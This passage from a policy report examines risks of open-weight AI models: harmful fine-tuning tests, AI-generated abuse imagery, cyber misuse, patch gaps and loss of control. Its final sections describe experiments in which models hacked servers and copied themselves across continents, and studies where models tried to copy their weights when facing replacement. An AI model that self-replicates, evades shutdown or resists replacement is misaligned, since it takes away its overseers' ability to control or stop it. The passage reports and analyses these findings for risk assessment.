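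The harmful training made very little difference to gpt-oss's hacking performance, which remained below o3's. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. Many of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Probably only an attacker who could retry unnoticed could make that many attempts.

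OpenAI's safety advisory group agreed that the modified model did not reach High capability. That finding and the model's small advantage over existing open-weight models contributed to the company's decision to publish.

The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI's team did not give the other open-weight models the same harmful training. But the team may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because it did not put the filtered biology texts back into the training data and its hacking exercises contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release.

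The results apply to one model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High capability without any one of them standing out, and a year later GLM-5.3 completed several simulated multi-stage attacks. The test is more useful as a method than for its results, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing models before release by deliberately retraining them to cause harm as a research priority.

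### Sexual abuse imagery

Wallace and colleagues measured laboratory capability, which is what a model can do under test. This differs from documented harm, where someone has used a model to hurt people, and from a forecast of what attackers will do. The strongest evidence of documented harm from open weights concerns images.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) attributes the problem partly to how easily people can modify these models, and finds that versions without safeguards are widely available. These images also harm real children, because some offenders train models on photographs of actual abuse, victimising the children in them again.

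The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025 and placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme category. The total was 14% higher than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 over the same period.

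If the two yearly totals are comparable, the count of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, but offenders may not have made fewer. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the foundation's video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, which probably helps explain the rise in videos. But the headline totals do not separate material made with open models from material made with closed ones, so they cannot show how much open release added.

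Open release probably still adds a lot of harm, because someone with an unrestricted model can privately make as much of this material as they like. Kapoor and colleagues warned that the volume might overwhelm the police. One more image model of the same quality would change little now, because offenders already have others. The first open model to produce convincing video adds much more harm, so developers of video models cannot justify release by pointing to the image models already available.

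### Cybercrime

Documented attacks that used open-weight models are harder to find. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed malicious software called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian officials. The software sent requests through Hugging Face to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which wrote commands for gathering information and documents from the infected computer. A competent programmer could have written such commands in advance, so the model probably added little to the harm.

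Criminals are interested in such tools. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a hacking tool that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was designed to run on private machines. But the sale of a tool does not prove that it works or that anyone has used it successfully, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

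Laboratory evidence is much more plentiful. De Gregorio reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of offensive hacking knowledge. A multiple-choice score is weaker evidence than a working exploit of the kind GLM-5.3 later produced.

Researchers have also tried to forecast the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company, and estimates the risk in each without AI and if every attacker made full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, not of open release. The method makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them, but its results are estimates rather than counts of attacks.

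So far, public evidence does not show that open-weight models have caused a large rise in cybercrime. This evidence is of very little use for judging GLM-5.3, because that model had been available for only about two months by the end of October 2026 and was much better at hacking than the models criminals could download before.

### Biology

No one is publicly known to have used an open-weight model to carry out a biological attack. The argument therefore depends on experiments, most of which test whether a model can answer questions. An attacker would also have to do laboratory work, which involves practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

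Hong and colleagues tested such work directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks and let only some of them use AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only internet access. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed the tasks with AI and five without it.

This is evidence against the claim that a chatbot could make almost anyone a capable virologist. But with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a smaller effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI having doubled the completion rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Nor did Hong and colleagues test the effect of open release, which would have required comparing people who had an unrestricted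 open-weight model with people who had only closed services and other existing tools.

Kapoor and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack beyond what the internet already provided. They doubted that information was the main obstacle. They may be right about novices, but a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise might benefit more, and none of this evidence tests that possibility.

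Even much larger trials could miss an important risk. Suppose a model raised an attacker's chance of causing a pandemic from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. No practical trial could detect that increase, but it might add more expected harm than thousands of frauds. Estimates of biological risk therefore depend heavily on judgement about rare events. The risk also depends on defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even if the model's advice was good.

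### Why misuse is hard to count

OpenAI and Anthropic can report misuse of their own services, but no developer has a record of what people do with a downloaded model. Kapoor and colleagues note that even a general cloud provider may not know which model its customers are running. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent misuse of closed models. CERT-UA could identify the Qwen model partly because LAMEHUG contacted it through an outside service. If the attackers had used the model to generate the commands beforehand on a private computer, investigators might never have known that they had used AI.

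Download counts don't measure how much harm a release adds, because a single copy may serve many users. Comparing crime before and after a release doesn't isolate its effect either, because other models come out in the same months, criminals change their methods, and victims may become more or less likely to report attacks.

Some of the harm from open release may be attributed to closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If an attacker then jailbroke a closed service this way, investigators would record misuse of the closed model, even though the open one had made it possible.

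An analysis of how much harm a release adds can become wrong within months. Tse and colleagues caution that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a model will eventually do, because other people can fine-tune it later and better tools may make it more capable.

The law also limits research on abuse imagery, since a tester who prompts a model for illegal images may commit a crime if it produces them. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to assess, without generating any images, whether someone has specialised an image model for such material. Model-hosting websites could use the method to find and remove such models. It does not show how many people have already downloaded a specialised model or what they have made with it.

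## How far behind are open-weight models, and does the delay give defenders enough time?

A new open-weight model does less harm if people have prepared for what it can do. They usually get some warning, because closed models tend to reach each new level of ability first. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to seven months behind. Companies can fix many software flaws in that time, but nobody has ever developed and tested a new vaccine so quickly.

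### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates subtract one date from another. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines a model's lag as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high and the model's own release. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had a lag of 3.4 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched.

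The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average since January 2026 at four months and 8 points.

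The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI scores the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range of about 148 to 159. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, which would make the lag more certain than any single score, but the lag's change from three months to four could still be due to chance.

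*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking.

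The most recent comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December 2026. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on release.

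In June, Dborin (2026) extended one index's trend line in *Prediction* and found that open-weight models would catch up with closed models on 3 December. He did not take the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
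|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
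| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tasks. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

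AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or failed to sustain a long plan. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them than short problems, and they contain no defenders who might notice an intruder. Still, the result was similar for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short problems but did worse in the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was released.

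Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test unrelated to hacking, which involves reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. A single overall figure is therefore a poor guide to the lag on a particular task.

Estimates can disagree even for one model and one skill. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking, while Barry put it at six to seven. They used different tests, and neither set is obviously better.

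Researchers also have to decide which closed models to count. Raschka counts only those the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind closed developers' unreleased models is therefore longer than his figures, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

The lag may also soon grow. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cited Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and gave reasons it might reach nine. The United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. American developers had also made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny having relied on it. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Raschka's count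 a few weeks later did not yet show a lag that long for the best open-weight model.

### What equal scores can hide

An open-weight model can match a closed one on a benchmark and still be less useful. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. But when CAISI tested the three models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% with credit for partial progress, while Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

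Public tests are especially likely to overstate a model's ability, because their questions and answers can end up in its training data. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 36 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test. Memorised answers may explain only part of the difference, because the tests also involve different tasks. In PortBench, models have to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

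Scores also become less informative as a test ages. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored between 90% and 96% on a well-known set of graduate science questions, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing all past models on one set of benchmarks because each benchmark is a product of its era.

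Scores leave out price, so an open-weight model can be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with the same score. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short problems that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 on average and Opus cost $12.50.

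For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI based this comparison on the developers' advertised prices, whereas an attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware instead. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's researchers asked again until it complied, which added almost nothing to the cost.

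### The lag as time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that attempts to permanently prevent most people from getting a dangerous AI ability will probably fail, because the cost of building a system with any given ability keeps falling. She called the period before the ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and urged governments and companies to use it to prepare.

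In 2024, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues described what such preparation might involve. Some measures prevent harmful use, others block attempted attacks, and others limit the damage afterwards. Against hackers, for example, an AI company can close criminals' accounts, and a hospital can patch its computers and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Closing accounts is largely ineffective once the weights are published, so the hospital has to rely more on patches and backups.

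The lag helps defenders only if they learn what the closed model can do, get access to it or to its findings, and act. They also have to guess how long they have. Published estimates compare a new open-weight model with the earlier closed model it matches, but defenders want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

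Defenders with access to closed models should still have some advantage when open-weight models reach the level closed models are at now. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by 5.7 months, and that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, by the time an open-weight model can handle a three-hour task, the best closed model can handle one of about six hours.

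### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview is the clearest case in which defenders knew from the start that their lead was limited. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the defenders in Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days later. Customers had been able to use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's filtered service since 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement.

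The 143-day count assumes that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were comparable. Fasano and colleagues thought they were, mainly because GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's V8 engine almost as often as Mythos Preview did. But if open-weight models lag by six to seven months, as Barry estimates, GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from roughly January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The count is therefore a fair measure of the lag in building exploits, but may be too short for hacking in general. It also overstates how much time defenders outside Glasswing had, because they had no access to Mythos Preview in April and had to wait for its users to report what they found.

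Fasano and colleagues report that those users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but the number that users have patched matters more.

Firefox shows how quickly defenders can find and fix flaws. Before Glasswing began, Anthropic researchers used Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It delivered fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that, with Mythos Preview, Mozilla got through about 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days.

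These totals overstate the number of ways an attacker could have broken in. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that several of the flaws were sandbox escapes. A sandbox confines the part of the browser that displays web pages, so an attacker needs a separate flaw to take over that part before using an escape. Mozilla values finding sandbox escapes because its older automated methods rarely catch them.

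Some of this work may not have required Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. If so, attackers and defenders outside Glasswing could both have used other tools during the 143 days.

### How long patching takes

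Firefox is close to the best case because one organisation with paid security staff controls the code and most copies update themselves. In many companies, somebody has to test a patch and schedule a time to install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

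The 55 days begin only when a patch is released, so the 143 days must also cover finding and fixing the flaw. Suppose a Glasswing participant finds a flaw on day 40 and the maintainers take 60 days to confirm it and release a fix. If their users then patch at the speed Verizon measured, half of them would have installed the fix by day 155. On day 143, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, more than half would still have been exposed.

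Some equipment takes much longer to patch or never gets patched. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to security cameras, door-access panels and heating controls, which owners rarely patch and sometimes don't know they have. A factory may also be unable to stop a production line every time a supplier issues an update. A ten-month lag would help such owners little more than a four-month lag.

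Patching can even help attackers for a while, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. This used to require scarce expertise. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview analyzed 18 recent Firefox patches and built eight working exploits without help. It also analyzed 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

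An open-weight model can now do at least some of this. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, with only one click needed from the victim. Mozilla could shorten the delay by publishing a fix and its update closer together. A company that installs updates once a quarter is exposed for much longer. The more flaws programmes like Glasswing uncover, the more patches attackers can study.

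### Does wider access favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance may depend on how good attackers and defenders already are. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later. They gave software flaws as one example.

Suppose a program has n flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

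n × a × (1 − d)

If an attacker and a defender with equally good tools each find 10% of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50%, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90%, the number falls back to nine, because the defender has already fixed nearly all the flaws the attacker finds. Better tools for both sides therefore make the program less safe up to a point and safer after it.

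A head start helps the defender because d rises before a does. If the defender reaches 50% while the attacker is still at 10%, the attacker has five usable flaws. Slow patching has the opposite effect. When both sides find 90% but a customer has installed only 60% of the fixes, d is effectively 54% on that customer's computers, and the attacker has about 41 usable flaws there instead of nine. The long-run advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect for defenders therefore depends on people installing patches, which finding more flaws doesn't ensure.

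Nobody knows where most real software now lies on this curve. In late October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in GitLab, a widely used software development platform, that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. He also reports that emergency responders were strained, but he takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were patching. Defenders have to know about a flaw to fix it, so a wave of disclosures may leave software safer in the end. Closed models also find flaws, so the disclosures are not evidence that open-weight models in particular made things worse.

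### Monitoring as a deterrent

Until GLM-5.2, attackers who wanted a highly capable AI agent had to use a closed service. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this deterred many of them. They could open fake accounts and trick a model into helping, but the company running the service logged what they did. If anyone discovered the attack, the logs could reveal the attackers' methods, goals and other targets.

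He writes that a group can do the same work privately with GLM-5.2 on eight Nvidia H200 chips. He expects criminals to start selling access to unrestricted models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords, so buyers won't need the hardware. He thinks AI could also run long romance and investment scams with very little human supervision.

The deterrent effect is plausible but hard to verify, because attackers who stay away leave no logs. Some attackers clearly were not deterred, since Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who used Claude for large parts of their operations. But Anthropic caught them, which also supports his argument. One reader of his essay wondered why attackers had not already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models in large numbers, and suggested that big models are hard to run and that outside hosts can monitor their customers. If that is right, the change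 Saxe describes will come gradually, as smaller models improve.

In the essay *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn considers it quite likely that people will be able to point GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, at real services on the internet and have it find and exploit flaws with almost no human involvement. Almost anyone with some savings could then keep attacks running day and night. If this prediction comes true, both the number of attempted attacks and their success rate will rise, and small organisations that were never worth a skilled hacker's time will become targets.

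Saxe wants the strongest models, including Mythos, to reach security teams and the companies that build their tools, even if attackers sometimes get access to closed services too. He does not conclude that governments should concentrate on keeping AI from attackers. In his view, defenders had so far used AI to fix flaws much faster than attackers had exploited new ones.

### When closed models refuse defenders

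Defenders also have reason to want open-weight models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in because closed models had refused to help, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Delangue may be right about defenders like Hugging Face, which employs people who can run a 750-billion-weight model in an emergency, and Papadatos may be right about hospitals, most of which have no such staff.

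Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that a closed model that openly refuses security work is at least predictable. They worry more about hidden restrictions that make a model perform worse. Their company, Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, tested whether eight models could rediscover 15 recently fixed flaws in an open-source web application. The models couldn't have looked up the answers, because the fixes were published after their training ended and they had no internet access. The best closed models still performed best, but Hacktron found the gap narrow enough to take open-weight models seriously for its own work.

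Closed developers can meet part of this need without publishing weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for access to their most capable hacking models, and in June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. A registered defender gets a stronger model than GLM-5.2, and the developer can still monitor its use. But the developer decides who qualifies, and a company that has not registered before an attack may not have time to register during one. Hugging Face needed a model that would help immediately, though any attacker could have downloaded the same model.

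### Biology has no patches

AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities. This warning applies particularly to biology, where nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

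The larger difference is how long defences take. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers overnight, and the fix removes that flaw permanently. Defending against a new disease means developing a vaccine, testing it on volunteers, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Approval in 11 months was a record, and it drew on years of earlier research into related viruses.

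An attacker could also choose a different pathogen, against which the new vaccine might do nothing. In the earlier calculation, better AI might raise a quickly, but clinical trials and factories limit how fast d can follow. The case for expecting defenders to catch up as AI improves is therefore weaker for pathogens than for well-maintained software, where it is fairly strong.

Some biological defences work against many diseases, so defenders can prepare them without knowing which pathogen an attacker will pick. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, cities can test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, and governments can stockpile masks and improve the ventilation of public buildings. These measures take years of spending, and compulsory screening also requires new laws. If open-weight models are roughly as far behind closed ones in biology as they are in hacking, a government that waits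 to start until a closed model becomes dangerous will almost certainly finish too late.

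## Could people lose control of AI systems built on open-weight models?

Loss of control occurs when an AI system no longer obeys even the person running it. This is different from misuse by a hacker, who downloads a model and wants it to follow his instructions. Most research on preventing loss of control concerns the companies that build the strongest models. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an online essay from 2025, argues that the danger is at least as great among people who build their own systems from downloaded models.

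### The argument from public weights

A company that suspects its model might misbehave can restrict what the model has access to, monitor its work and shut it down. Research on control is mostly about which of these precautions would be enough, so it assumes that whoever runs the model wants to take them. The essay points out that someone running a downloaded model may not bother. Its argument rests partly on established facts and partly on predictions.

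Capable weights are public and will stay public. When the essay came out, the leading example was DeepSeek's R1, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far more capable. The essay adds that one capable open model creates roughly the same risk as many, so restraint by most developers achieves little. One model is probably enough to give careless people access, but ten popular models may well have more careless users than one.

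People are also giving agents more freedom to act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Earlier tools mostly let agents read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let them carry out transactions, such as transferring assets. Agents built on closed models can use such tools too, and nobody knows how many of the agents using them run on open-weight models.

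Some people take no precautions. In April 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, an early agent, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage. The essay infers that somebody will eventually try every possible use of AI agents, however reckless. This is probably right for models with hundreds of thousands of downloads. But ChaosGPT was doing what its developer had asked, so it is an example of someone giving a system a terrible goal and letting it run, rather than of a system turning against its developer.

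The premise that nobody can switch off every copy is only partly established. Nobody can delete every downloaded file, but a file does nothing until someone runs it, and the owner of the computer running an agent can normally turn it off. People would permanently lose control only if the agent moved to other computers or resisted in some other way. No open-weight agent is publicly known to have done this outside an experiment. The essay's warning that one such failure anywhere could be catastrophic for the whole world is also a forecast about future models that can work alone for long periods and improve their own abilities.

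*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a sequel from February 2026, criticises a nearly 20,000-word essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for never mentioning open models. Amodei's main defences are to train good behaviour into the model, block dangerous outputs with classifiers and keep dangerous people from getting access. The sequel argues that none of these works once the weights are public.

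That is largely true of deliberate misuse but less true of loss of control. A careless user has no particular reason to remove a model's good behaviour, so he gets whatever alignment the developer achieved, unless his own fine-tuning accidentally damages it. But he has no one watching the agent when that alignment fails.

### What an agent needs to survive without an operator

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. This threat model treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

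Such an agent would need money, or some other way to get computers with chips powerful enough to run it. It would have to copy its weights and the software that lets it use tools onto those computers, then start the copy running. It would also have to keep enough copies running after people noticed and began shutting them down.

A simple calculation shows how these needs interact. Suppose each copy can try k suitable machines before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. On average, each copy leaves behind this many new ones:

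R = k × s

N copies become N × Rᵗ after t rounds, where R is the average number of copies each one leaves in the next round. If a copy can try ten machines and succeeds on 5% of them, R is 0.5, and 100 copies fall to about three after five rounds. If it succeeds on 20%, R is 2, and 100 copies become 3,200.

Air and colleagues write that people would have to disable every copy of an agent that spreads by itself. To end the spread, though, they would only have to keep the average number of new copies each copy makes below one, as with infections in an epidemic. They could do that by finding copies sooner or making machines harder to break into. A few surviving copies could still start a new outbreak if security later got worse.

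The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills involved. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best on simplified tasks that involved getting money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

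The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time, and less often if it could be detected along the way.

An agent must also try to spread, and the institute found no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite other studies in which models tried to spread when the situation encouraged it. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and were under work pressure. In another, some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that the operator would replace them. Researchers built these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the results do not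 measure how often it would occur in ordinary use. A reckless operator could also tell an agent to spread.

### Open-weight models that copied themselves

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the step earlier models had been weak at. They put a model on one server and told it to break into a second, copy an AI model and its supporting software there, and get the copy running. The second server ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw.

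| Model | Weights | Runs in which the model did not refuse | Share of those that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 36 | 81% |

The table leaves out refusals, which made up 62% of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs. Leaving them out is fair in a test of ability, especially since people can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

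The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. To spread, a closed model would first have to steal its weights from the company that runs it. Open release removes this obstacle to replication, because an open-weight model's weights are already on the machine where it runs and anyone can download them again. In a minority of successful runs, the agent fetched the model from Hugging Face without the researchers suggesting it.

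The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the instruction.

But Air and colleagues had made replication much easier than it would be on the open internet. They set up the target servers with suitable chips, pointed each copy at the next target and left out the defences that companies normally use. Each web application also held login details for its server, which real applications rarely do. The researchers think the main obstacle to real replication is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. They did not test this, or whether the copies could survive once people tried to remove them.

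An agent that tries to spread needs hardware to run on, and more capable models tend to need more of it. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so relatively many machines could host it. GLM-5.3, which is far more capable, needs about ten chips. At present, the models that could spread most easily are the least able to outwit people trying to stop them. That will change if small models keep improving.

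*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested a narrower skill, writing a self-copying program. An attempt succeeded only if the program's copies could also copy themselves. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. One of those two was Qwen3.6-27B. None of the 18 compressed models that the researchers ran on their own machines succeeded. Writing such a program is a long way from taking and keeping control of other people's computers, but the failures suggest that most models people can run at home still lack even this skill.

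### Why Concordia AI and Z.ai leave the risk out

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework for managing the risks of open-weight models leaves loss of control off its list of risks because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

Their claim concerns only what open release adds to the risk of people losing control of AI, not whether that risk exists. They are right that no known incident shows that open release adds to it. The Palisade experiment does not show this either, because the most successful model in it was closed.

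Still, an absence of incidents is weak evidence, because developers cannot observe downloaded models in use and a small failure could easily go unreported. Some effects of open release are also clear without any incident. An agent built on public weights does not have to steal them, and no developer can cut off its access to the model. Whether these differences matter much depends on what future models can do, which past incidents cannot settle. If the evidence appears only after a dangerous model is public, adding the risk to the framework will not undo the release.

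The open-weight framework adopts "red lines" from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, including one for loss of control. A developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses that line. But the open-weight framework does not analyse how publishing the weights changes this risk, so it gives developers little help in deciding how far below the line an open model should stay.

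Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and has a commercial interest in continuing. It would be unfair to attribute the omission to that interest alone, since the framework also openly describes how fragile safety training is. Still, Z.ai benefits if developers do not have to assess a danger they have so few ways to remedy after releasing a model's weights.

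### Would closed models give a warning?

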